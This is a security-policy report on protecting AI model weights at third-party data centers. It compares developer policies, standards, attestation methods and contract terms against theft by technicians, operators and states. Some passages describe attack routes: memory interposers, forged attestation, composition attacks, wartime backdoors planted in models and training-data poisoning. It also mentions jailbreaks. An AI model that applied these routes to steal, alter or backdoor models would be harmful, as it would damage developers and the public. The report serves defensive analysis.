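To reach most users, an attacker would have to alter many servers or change the stored weights before the servers load them. An operator or host state could do that more easily than a technician could. A customer with its own dedicated servers, such as a government department, would be easier to target because all its requests go to the same few machines.

The choice of equipment also changes. WireTap and TEE.fail only read memory, so they would help only indirectly, by letting an attacker forge an attestation for an unprotected machine and run an altered model on it. A compromised network card or management controller would be a more direct method if the server's memory protections are off.

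Spreading a model across several operators makes it easier to steal but makes alterations easier to detect, as the Ritual engineer explains for TEE networks in general. Each operator that holds a secret is another place to steal it, but one honest operator can reveal an alteration elsewhere because its results will differ. To make this comparison for an AI model, the developer would have to send the same test questions to each site with random variation turned off. The test could still miss a change that affects only answers on one subject.

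Tampering is also likely to attract different attackers than theft. A dishonest operator could profit from a stolen model but would gain little from making its customer's model worse, while an intelligence service might want a rival country's software to contain hidden flaws. Nevo warns that a backdoor planted by an adversary for use in wartime would not affect the AI company's profits in peacetime. Companies may therefore have less commercial reason to prevent hidden alterations than to prevent theft.

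Distillation can't change the original model, but poisoning its training data might. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* reports research in which the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a language model stayed nearly constant as the training set grew. An attacker could try this without entering a data center, and any effect that survived training would reach every copy of the model. Tampering with a server gives more control over timing and target, so it would suit an attacker who wanted to affect one customer during a crisis.

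## What do developers' policies and published standards assume about the operator?

Most developers' policies and published standards assume that the operator is trustworthy, or leave the question for later. Anthropic runs its models on hardware that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control, but its security policy does not settle whether it protects the weights from those companies' staff and executives. France's cybersecurity agency advises customers who distrust a cloud provider not to use it. The strictest standard, a draft from March 2026, would let almost nobody near the servers without a vetted escort, but it does not cover government orders to the operator.

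### The attackers in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from the company's models. The edition that took effect on May 14, 2025 is the most specific about potential thieves. Its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard, which Anthropic put into effect about a week later, should leave the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

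| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organized cybercrime and terrorist groups | States that specifically target Anthropic, for example with new methods or by compromising insiders |
| Corporate espionage teams | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources |
| States using broad, untargeted methods | Insiders whom a state has compromised |
| "Basic" insiders, with no access to systems that process weights | "Sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it |

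The exclusion of sophisticated insiders was new. Earlier editions had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic (2026) calls the change a minor revision in its log of policy updates. The company reasoned that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It thought they were more likely to get such a model through a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that defeats a model's safeguards, than through theft.

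The policy required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard even at partners' sites with different safeguards. It did not mention legal orders. A secret order forcing a cloud company to copy Claude's weights would probably count as a state specifically targeting Anthropic, a threat the standard excluded.

### Are a cloud company's staff insiders?

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka argued on LessWrong, the online forum he runs, that Anthropic was probably breaking its own policy. The policy required Anthropic to protect Claude's weights from corporate espionage teams, and Habryka said that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might each have one. Claude was available in so many of their cloud regions that copies of the weights had to be in many ordinary data centers. A senior executive could give a team almost unlimited physical access to those machines, for instance by having somebody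 alter the entry logs. Habryka thought a competent team with that much access could extract the weights without much difficulty.

The final step is plausible for a company that controls the hardware and the system software, at least on servers without a trusted execution environment (TEE). Habryka had no inside knowledge of how Anthropic's partners protect these machines, and inferred where the weights were from the list of regions.

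Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys its models, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He declined to discuss particular partnerships and later told Habryka that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope and doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners.

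Habryka and Karnofsky disagreed about who counts as an insider. Habryka took this to mean people who work for Anthropic, and estimated that 50 to 100 of them would be sophisticated insiders. Counting everyone at the cloud companies with similar access would raise the number to between 2,000 and 3,000. Karnofsky first cited a definition from the US government's cybersecurity agency to support a broader meaning. Karnofsky then explained that a sophisticated insider was someone with authorized access to the weights themselves, and could not say why the policy referred to "systems that process" them.

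| Meaning of "sophisticated insider" | Technician at a cloud company | Executive at a cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic worker with access to the relevant systems | Standard applies, as for any outsider | Standard applies, as for any outsider |
| Anyone with access to systems that process weights | Excluded | Excluded |
| Anyone with authorized access to the weights | Standard applies | Excluded only if authorized |

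Karnofsky interpreted the policy as promising protection against a repair technician who can reach a server but has no permission to see the weights. Karnofsky thought such people would find it quite difficult to steal the weights, but was not personally confident of this. Habryka replied that this interpretation strengthened the original accusation, because hundreds of people at the cloud companies might have the opportunity to steal them.

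Another participant defended the cloud companies by citing an outside review of Amazon's Nitro system. The security company NCC Group conducted the review and found no indication that an employee of the provider could access any host. This supports Amazon's claim about its administrators but doesn't rule out an interposer. Habryka also pointed out that Anthropic had published a paper on what confidential computing would require, and that most of the paper's recommendations were not standard practice in data centers.

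Both sides thought such a theft unlikely. Habryka put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 percent. Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, answered that the damage to Microsoft's market value would far exceed any gain. Habryka then imagined a world in which 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, stealing Claude made that 10 percentage points more likely, and the chance of getting caught was 10 percent:

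expected gain = 30% × 10% = 3% of the company's value

loss needed to deter the theft = 3% ÷ 10% = 30% of the company's value

A scandal that cost Microsoft a fifth of its value would not outweigh the expected gain from the theft. The calculation leaves out the risk of prison, which Hodak thought would matter more to executives than the share price. Habryka replied that Volkswagen's managers had committed fraud over diesel emissions for a smaller gain.

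### The policy since 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The edition that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), no longer contains the list of attackers or the definitions of insiders. During the dispute, Karnofsky had offered to push for clearer text, but he had also come to think that so much detail was unwise. The rewrite removed the ambiguous wording but left unclear whether a cloud company's staff are insiders.

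Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For more dangerous models, those that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, it recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, the level meant to stop ordinary operations by leading state agencies. It does not commit to adopting this security alone.

One recommendation is that developers restrict what their own employees and contractors can do, "up to and including the company's CEO", but the text doesn't extend this to hosting companies. Another is that companies bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat one another as threats to their model weights. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all build models and host other companies' models, so if such a regime covered them, a developer following this recommendation could stop guarding against the theft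 that Habryka described. The recommendations cover attackers backed by the most capable states, but not a government that orders a host to help.

Outsiders will find it hard to check how well the cloud sites are protected. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, but may withhold details about organizations it works with. It promises to give outside reviewers a version with very few redactions only when the report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information, or when its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. A separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, also covers protecting model weights, according to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*.

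Anthropic (2026) added goals for data center physical security and "platform security" to its Frontier Safety Roadmap in October 2026. It cited the growth of its own data centers and of "bare-metal" deployments, in which a customer rents a whole machine without the cloud company's virtualization software. The goals are part of a longer list of improvements, a strong majority of which Anthropic aims to achieve by July 2027.

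Earlier work put less weight on physical security. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a prototype of an extremely secure research environment, cut off from outside networks. The plan included physical controls, but the team did not focus on them and spent most of its effort measuring how much the isolation would reduce productivity. A second prototype checks that answers come from a specific set of weights, which could expose an operator who had altered a model but not one who had copied it. In February 2026 the company also listed a study of using confidential computing throughout model development as a possible project, but the study was not one of the two projects it began that spring.

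### France's judgment on hostile administrators

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, concludes in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that a TEE does not remove a developer's need to trust its operator. The agency considers the technology too weak to protect data against "a hostile administrator performing targeted, active attacks". This concern is broader than the 2025 interposer attacks, because an administrator may never touch the hardware. ANSSI published the paper on October 1, before the TEE.fail attack became public.

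The administrator controls everything around the protected program. Researchers have shown that an administrator can send a confidential virtual machine unexpected interrupts that change what it does, or make a protected program run one instruction at a time and watch for patterns that reveal its secrets. Chipmakers exclude some of these leaks from the attacks they try to prevent.

Startup is another weak point. The cloud company usually supplies the first firmware that runs inside a confidential virtual machine. ANSSI found that no cloud service let customers check every later step, from that firmware to the finished application, so a dishonest administrator could insert altered code. Many customers also keep their decryption keys in a service run by the same company, which gives the operator back much of the power the TEE was supposed to remove.

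ANSSI still recommends confidential virtual machines as an extra layer of defense because they make it harder for other customers or a casual snooper to read memory. It advises anyone who fears a targeted attack by the provider to choose a trusted provider or use dedicated hardware in a controlled building. The agency says customers with enough expertise can already rent bare-metal servers and control all the software. A frontier developer could fix some of the startup problems this way, but it wouldn't be protected from someone who opens the machine.

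ANSSI also judges that confidential computing alone does not satisfy section 19.6 of SecNumCloud, the French standard for trusted cloud services. That section aims to protect data from laws outside Europe, so a cloud company subject to American orders can't satisfy it merely by offering TEEs. The agency also notes that vendors' threat models exclude attackers with great power to coerce suppliers.

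### Standards that leave the operator for later

A February 2026 gap analysis by the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) found that developers and operators must either treat an AI site like a traditional data center or improvise their own controls. FAI studied only sites with one owner and one tenant, and noted that other ownership models would multiply the security problems. The analysis therefore leaves out much of what makes a third-party operator risky, such as remote-hands staff who work for a different company.

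Some of its advice would still apply to a rented site, such as isolating the network that connects the servers' baseboard management controllers (BMCs) and protecting checkpoints as strictly as the most sensitive systems. Checkpoints are portable copies of the model that engineers save during training so that they can resume after a failure.

NIST, the US standards institute, is addressing the computers first, in SP 800-239, a July 2026 draft by Guo and Tomlinson. The draft leaves buildings, personnel and supply chains to a later "correlative initiative", which would therefore cover almost every group with a chance to tamper with a server. NIST accepted public comments on the draft until September 25, 2026.

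More standards may follow. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop listed a talk by Bennett Tomlinson on an "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework", a talk by RAND's Jair Aguirre on a "RAND SL3 Standard", and working sessions on facilities, personnel and supply chains (NIST, 2026). This shows that people were working on both projects, but the agenda gives only titles, not what the projects would require or when they would be finished.

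An SL3 standard could do more in the near term to reduce the risk from technicians than an SL5 standard, because SL3 is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders and should be much cheaper to reach. Its value for hosted models will depend partly on whether RAND counts a hosting company's repair staff as insiders, which Anthropic's policy left unclear.

### The SL5 Task Force's draft

Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of a standard for SL5 in March 2026. Their task force wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. The task force thanks security executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Fluidstack, one of Anthropic's data center partners, but says they don't necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

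The draft's building requirements draw on ICD 705, the US rules for rooms where people handle highly classified intelligence. The most sensitive areas, called Red Zones, need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, alarms at every way in, and shielding against radio signals. People enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors. Inside a Red Zone, the machines that use the weights form a "Weight Enclave", which runs only approved, signed software and has a hardware limit on outgoing data.

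Only people with the highest of five levels of vetting may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorized people must be present. Someone at that level must continuously escort everyone else, including suppliers' engineers and staff one level down, and the operator must log what the escorted people do. A technician working alone with a valid work ticket could pass an ordinary audit but would break these rules.

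As part of vetting, everyone fills in a private version of the US government's background form for security clearances. At the upper levels, the organization also interviews applicants and people who know them. Staff at the middle level must report foreign contacts, and those above them must also report travel. The top group accepts restrictions after leaving the job. The organization rescreens people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

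The task force doubts that this is enough. Private companies can vet staff using only the records they may lawfully obtain, and the draft calls such vetting "inherently limited" against state intelligence services. The task force suggests that developers may need government help through classified contracts, shared information or new laws. It also questions whether strict monitoring of staff is feasible under privacy laws in California and Illinois.

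**Shielded racks.** Computers give off faint electromagnetic signals that a skilled attacker can sometimes interpret. The draft requires enclosures that weaken these signals by 100 decibels:

10^(−100/10) = 10⁻¹⁰

The shielding lets out only one ten-billionth of the signal's power. The task force hasn't decided whether it needs that much shielding. It protects against listening from outside the rack but not against a technician who opens the rack, although the technician would have to open an extra door and explain why.

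**Suppliers.** Operators would list and assess their suppliers and pass the same security requirements down to subcontractors. They would also use methods such as X-rays and electrical tests to inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards. These inspections are among the few published requirements that could plausibly reveal a passive interposer, if inspectors check the memory slots.

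Today's commercial AI chips don't meet the draft's requirements. The task force wants a chip that can refuse the main processor access to its memory, encrypt its links to other chips and perhaps erase its secrets when someone tampers with it. Nvidia's Blackwell generation falls short on the first requirement because it relies on a TEE in the main processor.

Current chips also can't prevent a "composition attack", in which a hostile server combines several permitted operations to leak data. In a research design called Ascend-CC, the chip's firmware checks that operations run in an approved order. A developer could instead merge many operations into larger programs and verify that none of these programs leaks data. This needs no help from the manufacturer but may complicate the developer's software. To get the other features, developers have to influence a chip during its design. The task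 force does not know whether suitable chips will arrive in time.

### What a shared colocation site would have to change

The draft has no separate rules for colocation, but its general requirements conflict with much of how shared sites operate.

| Feature | Common practice at shared sites | Under the SL5 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's space | A locked cage in a shared hall | A sealed and shielded room |
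| Repairs | Remote-hands staff, often alone | Two fully vetted people, or constant escort by someone fully vetted |
| Watching the work | A video link at some sites | No video-conferencing devices in the room |
| Emergencies | Guards and site staff with master keys | The same vetting or escort rules |
| Power and cooling | Shared | Dedicated power conditioning, with every pipe and cable opening secured |
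| Outside network | Ordinary internet connections | None; encrypted links to other SL5 sites only |

Staffing would be expensive. If a customer wanted two vetted people available at any hour, the room would need:

2 people × 168 hours = 336 hours a week

336 ÷ 40 = 8.4

That is at least nine full-time workers before allowing for holidays or illness. A customer with a whole hall could afford this, but one with a few racks probably could not. Several customers might share vetted staff, but one corrupt pair could then reach all of their servers. The draft doesn't specify whether these people must work for the developer or the operator.

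Shared utilities are a harder problem, because the building's owner can't easily give each tenant its own fire suppression or cooling. The task force leaves open how to isolate such systems between Red Zones. It also lets a company's chief security officer or site manager certify the site, which at a colocation site might mean that the operator certifies its own building. The task force asks whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance.

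Even a rebuilt site could not host a public chatbot inside the protected network, because that network has no outside connections. The draft is mainly intended for companies that use their best models internally to automate AI research. A developer that also sold access to one of those models would have to run another copy elsewhere, where the operator's staff might face much weaker controls.

The draft is also designed to resist the world's most capable states, but its list of attack methods omits legal orders to the operator. Two-person access gives little protection against such an order. The task force has not yet decided how to screen people who are not US citizens or who work at offices abroad, so the draft offers little guidance on whom to trust at a site in the Gulf.

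## What can a developer do about a building it does not control?

A developer can make theft much harder for a technician or an outsider, but it has little protection against an operator that decides or is ordered to break into the servers. Contract terms work only if the operator keeps to them, and the newest ways of checking a server's location rely on the operator being honest. The developer's most important decision is therefore which models to send to the building.

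### Which models leave, and how many sites hold them

Commercial services tend to spread a model's weights widely. Jain and colleagues note that a deployed model has to run on rented chips and in shared data centers in many places, and that its weights stay the same across millions of requests. Every site therefore has an identical copy, so a thief could take half of the weights from one site and the rest from another.

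Suppose that each of *m* sites has the same independent yearly chance *s* of leaking the weights. Then:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − s)^m

If *s* is 1 percent, the chance of a leak is about 5 percent with five sites and 18 percent with 20. Real sites are not equally secure, and *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter article by elsiejang1, argues that weights are only as secure as the weakest chip or data center that runs them. If 19 sites each have a 0.5 percent chance of a leak and the twentieth has a 10 percent chance, the total is again about 18 percent, and removing the weak site halves it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, so there is no record from which to estimate the real figures.

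A developer can start by sorting its models by how much harm a stolen copy would do. A model that only the developer's employees use doesn't need to be near customers, so it can stay in a building the developer owns. The best public model could run at a few large sites, and older or smaller models could run almost anywhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping an AI system's weights in the data center that trained it and perhaps a few others. The proposal is meant to let countries monitor how a model is used, but it would also leave fewer buildings to guard. Distant users would wait slightly longer for answers, and the developer would have less spare capacity if a site failed.

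*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests serving customers widely through a less capable "gateway" model, without sending the strongest model out. The gateway model writes the full replies and queries the strongest model, which may send back only a limited number of bits. If each answer were 10 bits long, a thief who hid the weights in the answers would need 1.6 trillion of them to get a 2,000-gigabyte model out. The strongest model's building would need a strict cap on outgoing data, which is much less useful in a rented building, where the operator controls the cables and somebody could carry out a drive.

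### What to put in the contract

Contracts between developers and operators are mostly confidential, so it is unclear how many developers have strong physical security terms. A customer that fills a whole campus can probably negotiate them, but one that rents a few racks may have to accept the operator's standard contract.

The most useful term is probably a right to have the developer's own employee present whenever anyone opens a server. This person can learn what the inside should look like and doesn't work for the operator. One escort at all hours requires:

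168 hours ÷ 40 = 4.2

or at least five full-time workers. If a repair takes an hour, 60 to 150 repairs a week would fill only 60 to 150 of those 168 hours, although some repairs would overlap. Five salaries are a minor cost for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs but a large one for a small site, which is another reason to use fewer, larger sites.

A locked cage protects the servers between repairs. The operator will want a key in case of fire, so the developer should have its own cameras in the cage and store the recordings elsewhere for longer than the usual 90 days. If the operator's staff do the repairs, the contract can require two people, ideally from different companies and paired at short notice.

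The contract should also cover parts. The developer can buy its own spare memory modules, keep them in a locked cabinet on site and refuse refurbished ones. It also needs the right to open servers and inspect them. Random inspections are a weak defense against a single hidden device. If inspectors opened 100 of a cluster's 12,500 servers each month, their chance of finding an interposer that stayed in place all year would be:

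1 − (1 − 100/12,500)^12 ≈ 9%

It would be better to inspect each server after a repair, before it loads any weights. This would mean 60 to 150 inspections a week, but the inspector could find a new device before it records anything.

Failed drives should go through a shredder on site while a developer representative watches. Failed processors need similar care because attestation keys may still be recoverable from them.

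The contract should require the operator to report every entry to the cage and every opened server, whatever the reason, because officials might not put a demand in writing. The developer can then compare these reports with the faults its own software recorded. But a contract can't make an operator break a secrecy order, so if the operator reports nothing, the developer can't tell whether nothing happened or a court has forbidden the operator to speak.

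These terms have to bind everyone with access. A GPU cloud that rents its building would have to put the same terms in its contract with the landlord. Financial penalties also mean little if the company that breaks the contract has few assets.

### Releasing keys only to known machines

A developer can keep a model's weights encrypted until a particular machine passes attestation. NVIDIA recommends this in a reference architecture for companies that run AI models. A key-release service checks each machine before giving it the key to decrypt the weights.

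Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* adds a check that lets users confirm the server is running the approved model before they send it private data. Anthropic calls this approach confidential inference and considers it one part of its effort to secure Claude's weights. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on interviews and a workshop with more than 20 experts, who ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among measures for protecting AI.

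NVIDIA intends its design partly for customers who run a developer's model on their own premises, and says the developer keeps "exclusive control" of the weights. That claim is too strong when the customer has physical access to the server, because the processor's trusted execution environment (TEE) isn't designed to resist interposers.

To tie the key to a site, the developer also needs to know which machines are there. Each Intel processor has an identifier that a confidential virtual machine can read. The operator can sign a list of the identifiers at each site, and the developer's key server can withhold the key from any machine not on the list. Intel recommended something similar in its response to the 2025 attacks, saying that owners can show which machines they control by identifying the platform certificates they hold.

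The developer can connect this list to the repair records, removing a server when somebody opens it and restoring it only after an inspection. The key server can also refuse any request that doesn't match a restart the developer expected. A thief would then need to tamper with a machine without anyone reporting the visit, or get past the inspector.

If the operator runs both the attestation check and the key store, it can approve its own machines. Intel offers an independent checking service, Trust Authority, and in April 2025 announced a private preview of it for some of Google Cloud's confidential virtual machines. A developer could instead run the key server in its own building.

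### Data Center Execution Assurance

A list of machines helps only if the report really describes the machine that will run the model. Rezabek and colleagues designed Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) to check this using a second chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). This small security chip keeps a running fingerprint of the software that loads as the server starts:

new value = hash(old value, fingerprint of the next program)

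The hash function combines the two inputs into a new fingerprint, so an altered program at any stage gives a different final value. On a bare-metal server, DCEA has four steps:

1. The server starts using an Intel feature called TXT, which measures the firmware, the operating system and the hypervisor and records the results in the TPM.
2. The TPM creates a signing key that works only if the server has started with the approved software. A certificate from the operator vouches for the TPM.
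3. The confidential virtual machine puts a fingerprint of the TPM's public key into its own attestation report.
4. The developer sends a fresh random number and gets back two signed reports, one from the TEE and one from the TPM. It checks that both include the number, that the TEE's report has the right TPM key, that the measurements common to both agree, and that the signatures lead back to Intel and the operator.

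DCEA is meant to stop an attacker who runs the virtual machine on a server in a basement and forwards the TPM requests to a genuine machine in the cloud. The two reports would then come from different machines, so their keys or measurements would not match. Forwarding also adds a delay that the developer may notice. Rezabek and colleagues formally prove that DCEA resists such attacks even if the attacker controls all the software underneath the virtual machine, as long as their assumptions about the hardware and the operator hold.

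The guarantee is weaker in an ordinary cloud service, where the TPM is usually emulated in software run by the operator. The operator also controls the TPM's certificates, so the developer depends on the operator's honesty.

DCEA is still a prototype, which its designers tested on Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX. Most of them work at Flashbots, a blockchain company. According to its article *Mind the Gap*, few large clouds offer the TPM access DCEA needs, and some may not want to reveal internal details. AMD's SEV-SNP lacks some of the measurements that DCEA compares.

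### Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement

Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is a simpler form of custody endorsement that uses two identifiers. One is permanent and belongs to the processor. The server generates the other when it first starts, and a factory reset replaces it. The process is:

1. The operator records the permanent identifiers of the processors it buys.
2. Intel signs a document that links those processors to the server's resettable identifier.
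3. The operator, or a company acting for it, signs an endorsement that the server with that resettable identifier belongs to a named owner.
4. The server includes the resettable identifier in its attestation report, and the developer looks for a matching endorsement.

An attacker's own server would fail this check, as it would with any custody endorsement. Unlike DCEA on a bare-metal server, POE doesn't check the software underneath the virtual machine.

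The tools for POE are available, but it is not clear that any cloud company uses them. Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's discussion board, announced a first version of the software in the post *Platform Ownership Endorsements*. That version could only extract the identifiers. By July 2026, Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) described free, open-source tools that also sign and check endorsements, in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*. Their document is a draft that expires in January 2027. Flashbots knew of no deployment timetable, and no large cloud company appears to have announced that it issues these endorsements.

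Under the draft, an endorsement gives the owner's name but no address. An operator with sites in Ohio and Abu Dhabi could use the same name for both, so a developer that wanted to keep a model in Ohio would still need a separate list of the machines there. Bronk and colleagues suggest that an operator could use a different signing certificate for each fleet or customer, which would let it cancel a group of endorsements at once. If the operator used a different certificate for each building, a developer could also accept only the endorsements from Ohio.

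| | DCEA | POE |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator certifies | The server's TPM | The server's identifier and owner |
| What the developer learns | The model runs on a machine whose TPM the operator certified | The model runs on a machine that belongs to a named owner |
| Checks the software underneath | Yes, on bare-metal servers | No |
| Shows the building's address | No | No |
| Detects an interposer | No | No |
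| Status in late 2026 | Prototype on Google Cloud | Draft specification and open-source tools |

### What both methods assume

Both methods rely on the operator's records instead of measuring a server's position, and those records can be out of date or false. Flashbots warns that someone could steal an endorsed server and restart it without a factory reset. The server would keep its identifier and could still pass as a machine in the cloud. A dishonest operator could also hand an endorsed server to an outsider.

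Intel's software makes endorsements last five years by default, and the draft has no built-in way to cancel just one. If thefts are equally likely at any time, a stolen server's endorsement would have two and a half years left on average. Monthly renewal would cut that to about two weeks. The developer can also remove a server from its own list immediately, but only if it learns of the theft.

In designing DCEA, Rezabek and colleagues explicitly assume that the operator doesn't tamper with the hardware, that nobody altered the machine before it arrived, and that sensitive keys are erased when it leaves. A server would pass every DCEA and POE check even if it had arrived with an interposer fitted or a bribed technician had opened it earlier that day.

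Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, argues that because of attacks like TEE.fail, the host of a sensitive TEE should be a neutral party with no reason to attack either side. Imamura considers cloud companies natural candidates if they are neutral. The argument is about services that inspect secret software, but it also applies to AI models. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are not neutral when they host a competitor's model, and even a neutral company can receive a government order.

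### RAND's secure inference data centers

RAND proposes secure inference data centers, which are SL5 sites whose buildings are designed entirely around running finished models and are meant to resist the most capable states. The design divides the computers into separate areas and uses data diodes, links that carry data in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source at one end and a sensor at the other, so it cannot send anything back. The design includes only the features the site needs and uses mathematical proofs to check the rules for moving data between areas.

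RAND says companies could build these sites now with proven technology, and recommends starting detailed designs and prototypes. But it acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

These restrictions would rule out many commercial services. An AI agent that browses the web or edits a customer's files needs frequent two-way traffic with the outside world. Keeping the software fixed makes it harder to correct faults or introduce a new model. Limited access also delays repairs. If a site with 12,500 servers needed 8 to 22 repairs a day but admitted technicians only once a month, 240 to 660 servers, or about 2 to 5 percent, would be broken by the end of the month.

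A developer couldn't add most of these protections to a rented data hall, because they depend on how the site is built and wired. The developer would have to commission the building, and if another company ran it, that company would still control who could enter.

A smaller tamper-resistant device, such as a "secure weight module", might eventually offer an alternative. This specialized hardware would protect the weights from theft or misuse. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked it eighth in importance, and its estimated development time is 18 months to four years.

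### Measures against four threats

The ratings are rough judgments. The last row assumes that the developer keeps the weights in a building it controls.

| Measure | Rogue technician | Tampered part | Dishonest operator | Compelled operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own escorts | Strong | Partial: may notice an added device | Partial: the operator could wait until they leave | Weak: officials can exclude them |
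| Two-person repairs | Strong unless the pair collude | None | None: the operator directs both people | None |
| Approved spares and inspections | Strong | Strong for added devices, weak for altered chips | Partial: the operator may remove the device first | Weak: officials can delay an inspection |
| Destruction of failed parts | Strong for discarded parts | Partial: stops altered parts from returning | Weak | Weak |
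| Notice of every access | Partial: reveals unexplained visits | None | Weak: the operator writes the notices | None under a secrecy order |
| Cap on outgoing data | Partial: doesn't stop theft of a key | Partial | Weak: the operator controls the cables | Weak |
| Keys only for listed machines | Partial: doesn't stop a tap on a listed machine | None | Weak: the operator supplies the list | Weak: officials can demand a false entry |
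| RAND's design | Strong | Probably strong | Depends on who runs the site | Depends on who runs the site |
| Keeping the weights elsewhere | Strong against the operator's staff | Partial: the developer's own parts need checks too | **Only this reliably helps** | **Only this reliably helps** |

If the developer's own building is in the same country, the government can still demand the weights. But it would have to send the order to the developer, which would then know about it and might be able to challenge it in court. To put the weights beyond that government's reach, the developer would have to keep them in another country.
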